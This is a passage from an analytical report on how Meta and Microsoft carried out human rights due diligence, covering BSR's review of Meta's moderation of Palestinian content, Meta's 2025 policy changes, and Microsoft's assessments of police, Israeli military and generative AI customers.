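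Rights groups welcomed the review but did not accept all of its conclusions about bias. In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch (2022) and others described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". BSR's evidence does not establish intent, though interviews with Meta's staff were unlikely to reveal it. Whether the bias was intended also matters less for the people affected, because a neutral rule can discriminate in its effect, and BSR counted non-discrimination among the rights that Meta had harmed.

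BSR wrote that Meta's "actions", which it defined to include omissions, appeared to have harmed Palestinians' rights to free expression, assembly, political participation and freedom from discrimination. It did not classify Meta as causing, contributing to or being directly linked to these harms. The finding still goes further than BSR's Myanmar report, which treated Facebook as only linked to the harm when it failed to remove incitement. A company that wrongly deletes a lawful post causes the harm itself, so under the UNGPs Meta owed remedy to users whose posts it wrongly deleted.

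BSR's recommendations on remedy were more limited. It found that users who had not appealed still had wrongful strikes (penalties) on their accounts, but none of its 21 recommendations was for Meta to find and remove these strikes. It did ask Meta to preserve content that victims might need in later proceedings.

### What Meta did with the 21 recommendations

In September 2022 Meta committed to implement ten recommendations and parts of four others. It promised to study the feasibility of six and declined one. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 as fully implemented by June 2025, with one in progress and four closed without further action.

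The figure of 16 is generous because Meta's "complete" category includes partial implementation, and because Meta had moved into the count four recommendations that it said it already met before the review. The table shows the five recommendations still open in mid-2024.

| BSR's recommendation | Meta's commitment in 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users precisely how a post broke the rules | Implement in part | Dropped because other work had priority |
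| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Study feasibility | System launched in November 2024 |
| Publish the number of government requests to remove content under Meta's own rules | Implement | In progress in 2025, then declared complete |
| Track hate speech by the group it attacks | Study feasibility | Dropped for lack of resources |
| Give more staff and resources to the channels for urgent reports from outside groups | Implement in part | Declared complete after changes to scope and tools |

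The routing of Arabic dialects addresses a likely cause of the wrongful removals and is probably the most useful result, although it came three and a half years after the crisis. The outcome on government requests is much weaker. BSR had said Meta should count requests from bodies such as the Israel State Attorney's Office. In March 2026 Meta declared the work complete, citing mainly reports that cover requests from EU member states and Turkey but not Israel.

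Later complaints suggest the problems persisted. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, wrote that Meta severely over-moderated Palestinian voices throughout 2024 and largely left Hebrew incitement in place. It also disputed Meta's claim to answer urgent reports faster, citing its own helpdesk's experience. SMEX gave no measurements, and Meta published no error rates in its final update.

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre asked Meta about heightened due diligence in Israel and the occupied territories. According to the centre's *Meta response on heightened human rights due diligence in OPT/Israel*, Meta sent BSR's review, its own 2023 progress update and its December 2023 reply to Human Rights Watch's allegations of systematic censorship. But BSR's evidence came from a few weeks in 2021, long before the Gaza war.

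### What the annual reports contain

Meta has published five annual human rights reports, as it promised in its 2021 human rights policy. The newest (Meta, 2026) covers 2025 and is organised around eight salient issues from a company-wide assessment in 2022: free expression; privacy; equality and non-discrimination; life, liberty and security; the best interests of the child; political participation; freedom of association and assembly; and health.

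For each issue, Meta gives examples of possible harms and of what it did about them. It calls these harms "inherent" risks and does not estimate how much risk remains after its safeguards. It names no new country assessment. In a case study on the Democratic Republic of Congo, Meta describes how warnings from local partners led it to apply its crisis protocol, but it does not measure how much harmful content users saw afterward.

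The 2022 assessment predates Meta's first Llama language model, which came out in February 2023. The 2025 report describes the launch of Llama 4 and the Meta AI assistant, filters on training data, tools for outside developers and a way to process WhatsApp requests without Meta reading them. It also covers planned parental controls on teenagers' conversations with AI. Meta's Frontier AI Framework sets risk thresholds for catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Neither the report nor the framework includes a human rights assessment of Llama or the assistant, and Meta gives no results from testing either system for discrimination or privacy harm.

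Outsiders can check some of the report. The Oversight Board publishes its own rulings, and Meta links to its policies and to case studies of government demands. The Global Network Initiative, which sets standards on free expression and privacy for technology companies, found in its latest assessment that Meta had made "good faith efforts" to apply those standards.

Most of the figures, however, measure activity rather than results. Meta says it removed 159 million scam ads and consulted more than 615 outside stakeholders on policy, but does not say how many scams it missed or what the consultations changed. It also says a campaign against gang recruitment in Latin America produced a "measurable increase" in users deactivating accounts and unfriending people, but does not give the figure.

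### The January 2025 changes to content moderation

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and relax its rules on hateful conduct. The new rules allow users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. Meta also focused its automated detection on illegal content and severe violations, and began to rely on user reports for less severe ones.

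Meta had a human rights argument for some of these changes, because wrongful removals restrict free expression, as BSR had found in both Myanmar and Palestine. Meta now required its systems to be more confident before taking a post down, and its 2025 report lists the changes among its measures to protect free expression. But weaker enforcement can also expose minorities to more abuse, so Meta needed to assess both effects before the launch.

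In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The Board noted that Meta had not published any prior due diligence. It asked the company to assess how the changes affect LGBTQ people, immigrants and countries outside the West, report to the Board every six months and publish the results. It also asked whether reducing automated detection would do more damage in countries at war or in crisis.

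That June, in an update to its *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), Meta said it had assessed the risks beforehand and considered safeguards "such as the availability of other policies and user reports". The Board had asked for a new assessment, but Meta promised only to study whether one was feasible, and it was still doing so in March 2026. The 2025 annual report repeats the claim that Meta assessed the risks beforehand but adds no detail.

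Meta may well have carried out some internal review, but nothing it has published shows that any such review met the UNGPs. It has not said who did the work, when they did it, which groups they consulted or what they found. Reliance on user reports is also a weak safeguard to cite, because it was part of the change under assessment and puts more of the work on the people under attack.

Evidence about the effects of Meta's 2025 policy changes is still disputed. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found in June 2026 that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta denies that the changes fuelled a rise in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Counts of hate speech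 by target would help to settle the question, but Meta decided in 2025 not to collect them, although BSR had recommended it.

Meta chooses what to assess and publish in its annual reports, but in the EU the Digital Services Act removes much of that choice. Meta must assess the risks that Facebook and Instagram pose to fundamental rights at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the assessments and audits with confidential material removed. The European Commission can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

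## Microsoft's assessments: police customers, the Israeli military and generative AI

Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI to police forces and armies, and much of the human rights risk comes from what those customers do. In 2018 the company commissioned a human rights impact assessment of AI, which laid the foundation for its Responsible AI programme a year later, according to Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025). Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) records that people consulted in the 2018 assessment named three factors that can give a company more leverage over a customer: whether the product is customised, whether the customer could easily buy it elsewhere, and whether the relationship is continuing.

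### The 2023 assessment of police and immigration customers

In June 2021 a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed a shareholder resolution about Microsoft's government customers. It asked the company to hire an independent expert to assess how its products harm Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. Microsoft agreed in October, and the shareholders withdrew the resolution.

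Microsoft paid Foley Hoag, the law firm that also assessed Meta in India, to carry out the study. Foley Hoag's human rights practice had helped Ruggie draft the UNGPs. The firm worked from March 2022 to April 2023 and remained independent in its research, consultations and content. In June 2023 Microsoft published the firm's own report, which runs to about fifty pages. Meta had not published the firm's own report on India.

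Foley Hoag interviewed more than fifty people, including representatives of thirty-five outside organisations and eleven senior Microsoft executives. The executives all worked in legal and corporate affairs, and Foley Hoag mentions no interviews with the engineers who built the products. Racial justice and immigrant rights groups spoke for the people affected, and three former officials gave the government's side.

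Microsoft excluded its military business from the study, although the resolution had asked for it to be included. Executives argued that military work raised separate legal and technical questions and would make the study too broad. Foley Hoag discussed the decision with roughly twenty civil society representatives. Many were disappointed, and some said that military and civilian uses of the products were intertwined.

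Foley Hoag also did not read any contracts between Microsoft and US agencies, because they were confidential and too numerous. This was a serious gap, since Microsoft's involvement in a harm depends on what it sold and how much help it gave. The firm did read the standard terms, which barred US police departments from using Azure's facial recognition and prohibited customers from violating the rights of others. It found no clause in them that mentioned the UNGPs or Microsoft's own human rights policies.

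Foley Hoag called Microsoft a human rights leader among technology companies but found that the company had few internal procedures for spotting human rights risks. Microsoft relied on lawyers and other staff close to each product to notice problems and report them to a small central team.

### How involved Microsoft was

The assessors looked at three harms: discriminatory surveillance, invasion of privacy, and discriminatory arrest and imprisonment. They began with Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, on which customers store data and run their own software. They concluded that Microsoft is "at most" directly linked to an agency's abuses if it only licenses Azure to that agency.

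Foley Hoag was uncertain even about linkage. It reasoned that agencies could not carry out such advanced surveillance without technology like this, but that the customer decides how to use it, just as a buyer of building materials can build a warehouse or a detention camp. It left the question open but still advised Microsoft to reduce the risk.

It took the same view of software that others build on Azure, though one of its examples fits poorly because Microsoft did more than supply materials. At a Microsoft event in 2018, staff of the San Diego County sheriff created Coptivity, a voice assistant that can tell an officer about a driver's criminal and mental health background. Microsoft then promoted it in a blog post and a video.

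Microsoft's connection was closer where it had helped to build a system. In 2012 the company and the New York police jointly developed the Domain Awareness System, which combines camera feeds, licence plate readings, emergency calls, arrest records and gunshot alerts. Microsoft called it "tailor made", and the police were to receive 30% of the revenue from sales to other customers. Foley Hoag found that Microsoft was directly linked to abuses that such a system enables. It did not find that Microsoft had contributed to them, but said the question was "a close one".

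Foley Hoag's argument against contribution is weak. It compared the New York system with two examples from UN guidance. Building and maintaining a detention camp where inmates suffer abuse could be contribution, while lending to a business that evicts communities in breach of agreed standards might be only linkage. Foley Hoag thought the system was closer to the loan, but Microsoft designed the system with the police, and a lender does not usually design what the borrower builds. Foley Hoag also treated enabling abuse as a sign of linkage, although Ruggie, whom it quotes, lists enabling among the factors that can move a company towards contribution.

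Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group that had helped develop the resolution, made a broader objection in *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*. It pointed out that Foley Hoag cited none of the B-Tech Project's papers, which address this question. It also rejected the comparison with building materials, arguing that cloud and AI products are far more sophisticated and harder to replace.

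Open MIC is right about the missing citations. Its argument about Azure is less convincing because, under the B-Tech guidance, a company can contribute to human rights harm through a product but is not presumed to do so. The guidance matters more for New York. The table applies B-Tech's three factors to the facts in Foley Hoag's report.

| B-Tech factor | Points towards contribution | Points away from it |
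|---|---|---|
| Whether the company made the harm possible | Microsoft designed the system with the police and tailored it to their needs | Police officers decide whom to watch, stop or arrest |
| Whether its design or marketing encouraged harmful use | Microsoft planned to sell the system to other forces and share the revenue | It promoted the system for preventing crime and terrorism |
| Whether it knew of the risk and failed to act | Discriminatory policing was well known; no group interviewed said that Microsoft had sought its views during development | The system has no facial recognition, and police policy forbids racial profiling |

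There is strong evidence that Microsoft made such harm possible, but only weak evidence that it encouraged it. Microsoft should also have known of the risk. Its preventive steps are harder to judge because the main safeguards Foley Hoag describes for the New York system come from the police force's own policy, and Foley Hoag had not read Microsoft's contract. On balance, these factors suggest that Microsoft contributed to any abuse that depended on the combined data. Foley Hoag did not document a specific case of such abuse, though Open MIC says that the US immigration agency ICE uses the system's database to find people to deport.

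In *Respect and promote human rights*, Microsoft commits to access to remedy where it "may have caused or contributed to" harm. This commitment does not cover people affected by harm to which Microsoft is found to be only linked. Foley Hoag suggested that Microsoft might voluntarily support remedy where it had provided consulting services, for instance by funding racial justice projects in the communities concerned.

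### What became of the recommendations

Foley Hoag made 23 recommendations, nearly all phrased as things Microsoft should "consider". They included citing Microsoft's human rights statement in government contracts, training high-risk agencies before supplying a product, keeping a database of due diligence on high-risk products, and opening a channel for complaints from civil society. Open MIC supported the recommendations and asked Microsoft to publish a timetable and report its progress.

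Some of Microsoft's later steps match Foley Hoag's advice. The firm had proposed adding human rights options to the portal where employees report misconduct, and in autumn 2025 Microsoft added a section for concerns about how it develops and deploys technology. But Microsoft presented this as part of its response to events in Israel, so it is unclear whether Foley Hoag's advice influenced the change.

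Foley Hoag had also advised Microsoft to consider assessing its business with military agencies. In a late-2025 briefing, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, shareholders wrote that there was no public confirmation that it had done so.

### The Israeli Ministry of Defense

In early 2025 the Guardian and the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had relied on Microsoft's technology during its offensive in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to do more fact-finding. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms.

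In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud services from other companies, a description that fits Project Nimbus. Microsoft still said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza, but a review with those limits could not support that conclusion.

On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the military intelligence group Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to the shareholders' briefing, the journalists reported that the archive held about 200 million hours of recordings in a customised, separate area of Azure, and that the military used it to help choose targets. They drew on internal Microsoft documents and eleven sources from the company and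 Israeli intelligence.

Nine days later Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It disabled certain storage and AI services for one unit, but kept the ministry as a customer.

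The people under surveillance may have gained little from this. The press reported at the time that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud provider. The 2018 assessment had identified substitutability as a factor in leverage, and the ministry apparently had an alternative provider.

Microsoft gave its final account in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released on 4 June 2026, according to press coverage quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed since September.

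### Why this was not a human rights impact assessment

Covington started from the Guardian's allegations, whereas an HRIA starts from the people whose rights are at risk. Lawyers directed the work and drew on Microsoft's business data, and Microsoft based its action on its terms of service. In its summary, Microsoft reports no interviews with Palestinians and no ranking of harms by severity. It does not say whether it caused, contributed to or was directly linked to any harm, and it offers no remedy to the people whose calls the unit recorded.

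Covington's narrow question led to quick results. Microsoft cut off services about six weeks after announcing the firm's review, whereas Foley Hoag's study took more than a year.

Microsoft's level of involvement therefore remains unsettled. Foley Hoag's view that a cloud provider is at most directly linked to harm applied to a company that only licenses its products. The Guardian reported that Microsoft customised part of Azure for Unit 8200 and that some of its engineers knew the data included raw intelligence. If so, the case looks more like the New York one. Microsoft had said in May that it had not created or provided surveillance software for the ministry.

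Nobody working on the investigation looked at the ministry's content. Microsoft's reason is that customers have a right to privacy. This is a serious reason, because hospitals, newspapers and human rights groups also use its cloud, and they would have cause to worry if the company opened customers' files whenever someone made an allegation. But the Palestinians on the recordings also had a right to privacy, and Microsoft's rule against looking at customers' content prevented it from checking directly whether a customer was violating that right.

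The privacy argument does not fully explain why the earlier review found nothing. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the Guardian had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. The shareholders replied that the Guardian had relied partly on Microsoft's own documents. Covington also found its evidence in business data, without opening any customer content. Microsoft has not published the earlier review, so outsiders cannot tell whether its investigators missed those records or never asked for them.

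### The objections and Microsoft's follow-up

Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) welcomed the September decision as "an important first step" and called for a full review of Microsoft's business with the Israeli authorities. Covington's inquiry was much narrower. The shareholders noted that it appeared to focus on surveillance and omit the allegation that the military had used the recordings in operations that endangered civilians.

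Access Now's *Microsoft, come clean about your ties to the Israeli military* criticized the company for completing its review without releasing the findings it had promised. On 7 May 2026, Access Now, Amnesty International, EFF and two other groups asked Microsoft to publish the findings and to suspend business tied to serious abuses. The June summary only partly met the request for publication. Microsoft did not publish Covington's report or its list of suggestions, and it did not name the unit.

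The shareholders also questioned the independence of Covington, which has a long commercial relationship with Microsoft. Smith, who oversees Microsoft's human rights commitments, was once a partner at the firm. These ties make it more important to publish the full report, although they do not show that the findings were wrong, and the findings did go against an important customer.

On 1 July 2025, before the Guardian's August report, 59 shareholders holding more than $80 million in shares filed a resolution asking Microsoft to report on how well its due diligence detects customers' misuse of its AI and cloud products. In their briefing, they cite Foley Hoag's advice on military business as a warning that Microsoft had not visibly acted on. The advice was sound, but the 2023 study covered US agencies, and adding the US military would not have extended it to an Israeli intelligence unit.

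Microsoft announced five follow-up steps in June 2026, based on Covington's suggestions and its own ideas.

| Step | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stronger human rights review before national security contracts | Changes "well underway" |
| Closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US | Under review, with changes to follow |
| Periodic review of its acceptable use and national security policies as projects or events change | In development, along with clearer triggers for extra due diligence |
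| More guidance for employees on acceptable use and when to raise questions | Training under improvement |
| More ways for employees to report concerns | New section of the reporting portal already open, with anonymous reporting |

The contract review is probably the most valuable step, given the leverage Google signed away in Project Nimbus. The periodic reviews could catch a customer whose use of a product changes during a war. Guidance and reporting channels address Microsoft's dependence on individual employees to notice risks, the weakness Foley Hoag found in 2023. However, employees can report only what they can see, and none of the steps changes the rule on customer content. Microsoft set no deadlines, but it plans to give updates in its annual human rights reports.

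Despite these steps, IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group, argued in a new shareholder proposal in July 2026 that the case showed ineffective due diligence and that Microsoft might be unable to detect other serious violations.

### Generative AI

In 2024 Microsoft commissioned two broader HRIAs. One covered its whole business, from suppliers to the use of its products. The other covered the development and deployment of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or video. Microsoft published only executive summaries of these two, although it had released the actual report by Foley Hoag.

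According to Microsoft, the two studies confirmed that its policies addressed its most salient risks, and helped it see where to strengthen governance, tailor training and consult outsiders more. These conclusions are reassuring and very general. In the AI chapter of its annual report, the company does not say who assessed generative AI or link any finding to a particular product, such as its Copilot assistant.

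The company-wide study identified five salient issues: accessibility, digital safety and privacy, responsible AI, labour rights and employee wellbeing, and responsible sourcing. None specifically concerns harm by government or military customers, although the same annual report describes how allegations about the Israeli ministry "tested" Microsoft's processes.

Microsoft gives extra scrutiny to some uses of AI. Its Sensitive Uses review applies when employees help to develop or deploy an AI system that could seriously injure someone, affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. Customers also need approval for certain services, including facial recognition and synthetic voices. These controls fit products that look dangerous at the point of sale, unlike the ordinary cloud storage that was central to the Unit 8200 case.

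BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (February 2025) covers risks and opportunities across the organisations that build, supply and use generative AI. Hoh, Nigam and colleagues (2025) write in *BSR, the sustainability-focused NGO, conducts human rights assessment to Address GenAI impacts* that the assessment aims to help people who work on responsible AI and encourage openness in the field. An industry-wide study can trace a risk from one company to the next, which an assessment of Microsoft alone may miss, but it cannot show whether Microsoft's own safeguards work.

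BSR published eight practical guides with the assessment, including one on remedy. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) discusses the benefits and limitations of human rights assessments for AI. It advises companies on building human rights methods into their other impact assessments and extending that work across the organisation.

Such methods could fit into the process already set out in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The standard requires product teams to identify who will use a system's output, who will be subject to the resulting decisions and which groups may get worse results, including people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. In 2023, Foley Hoag recommended that Microsoft review this work for the riskiest uses and check that teams had followed the standard.
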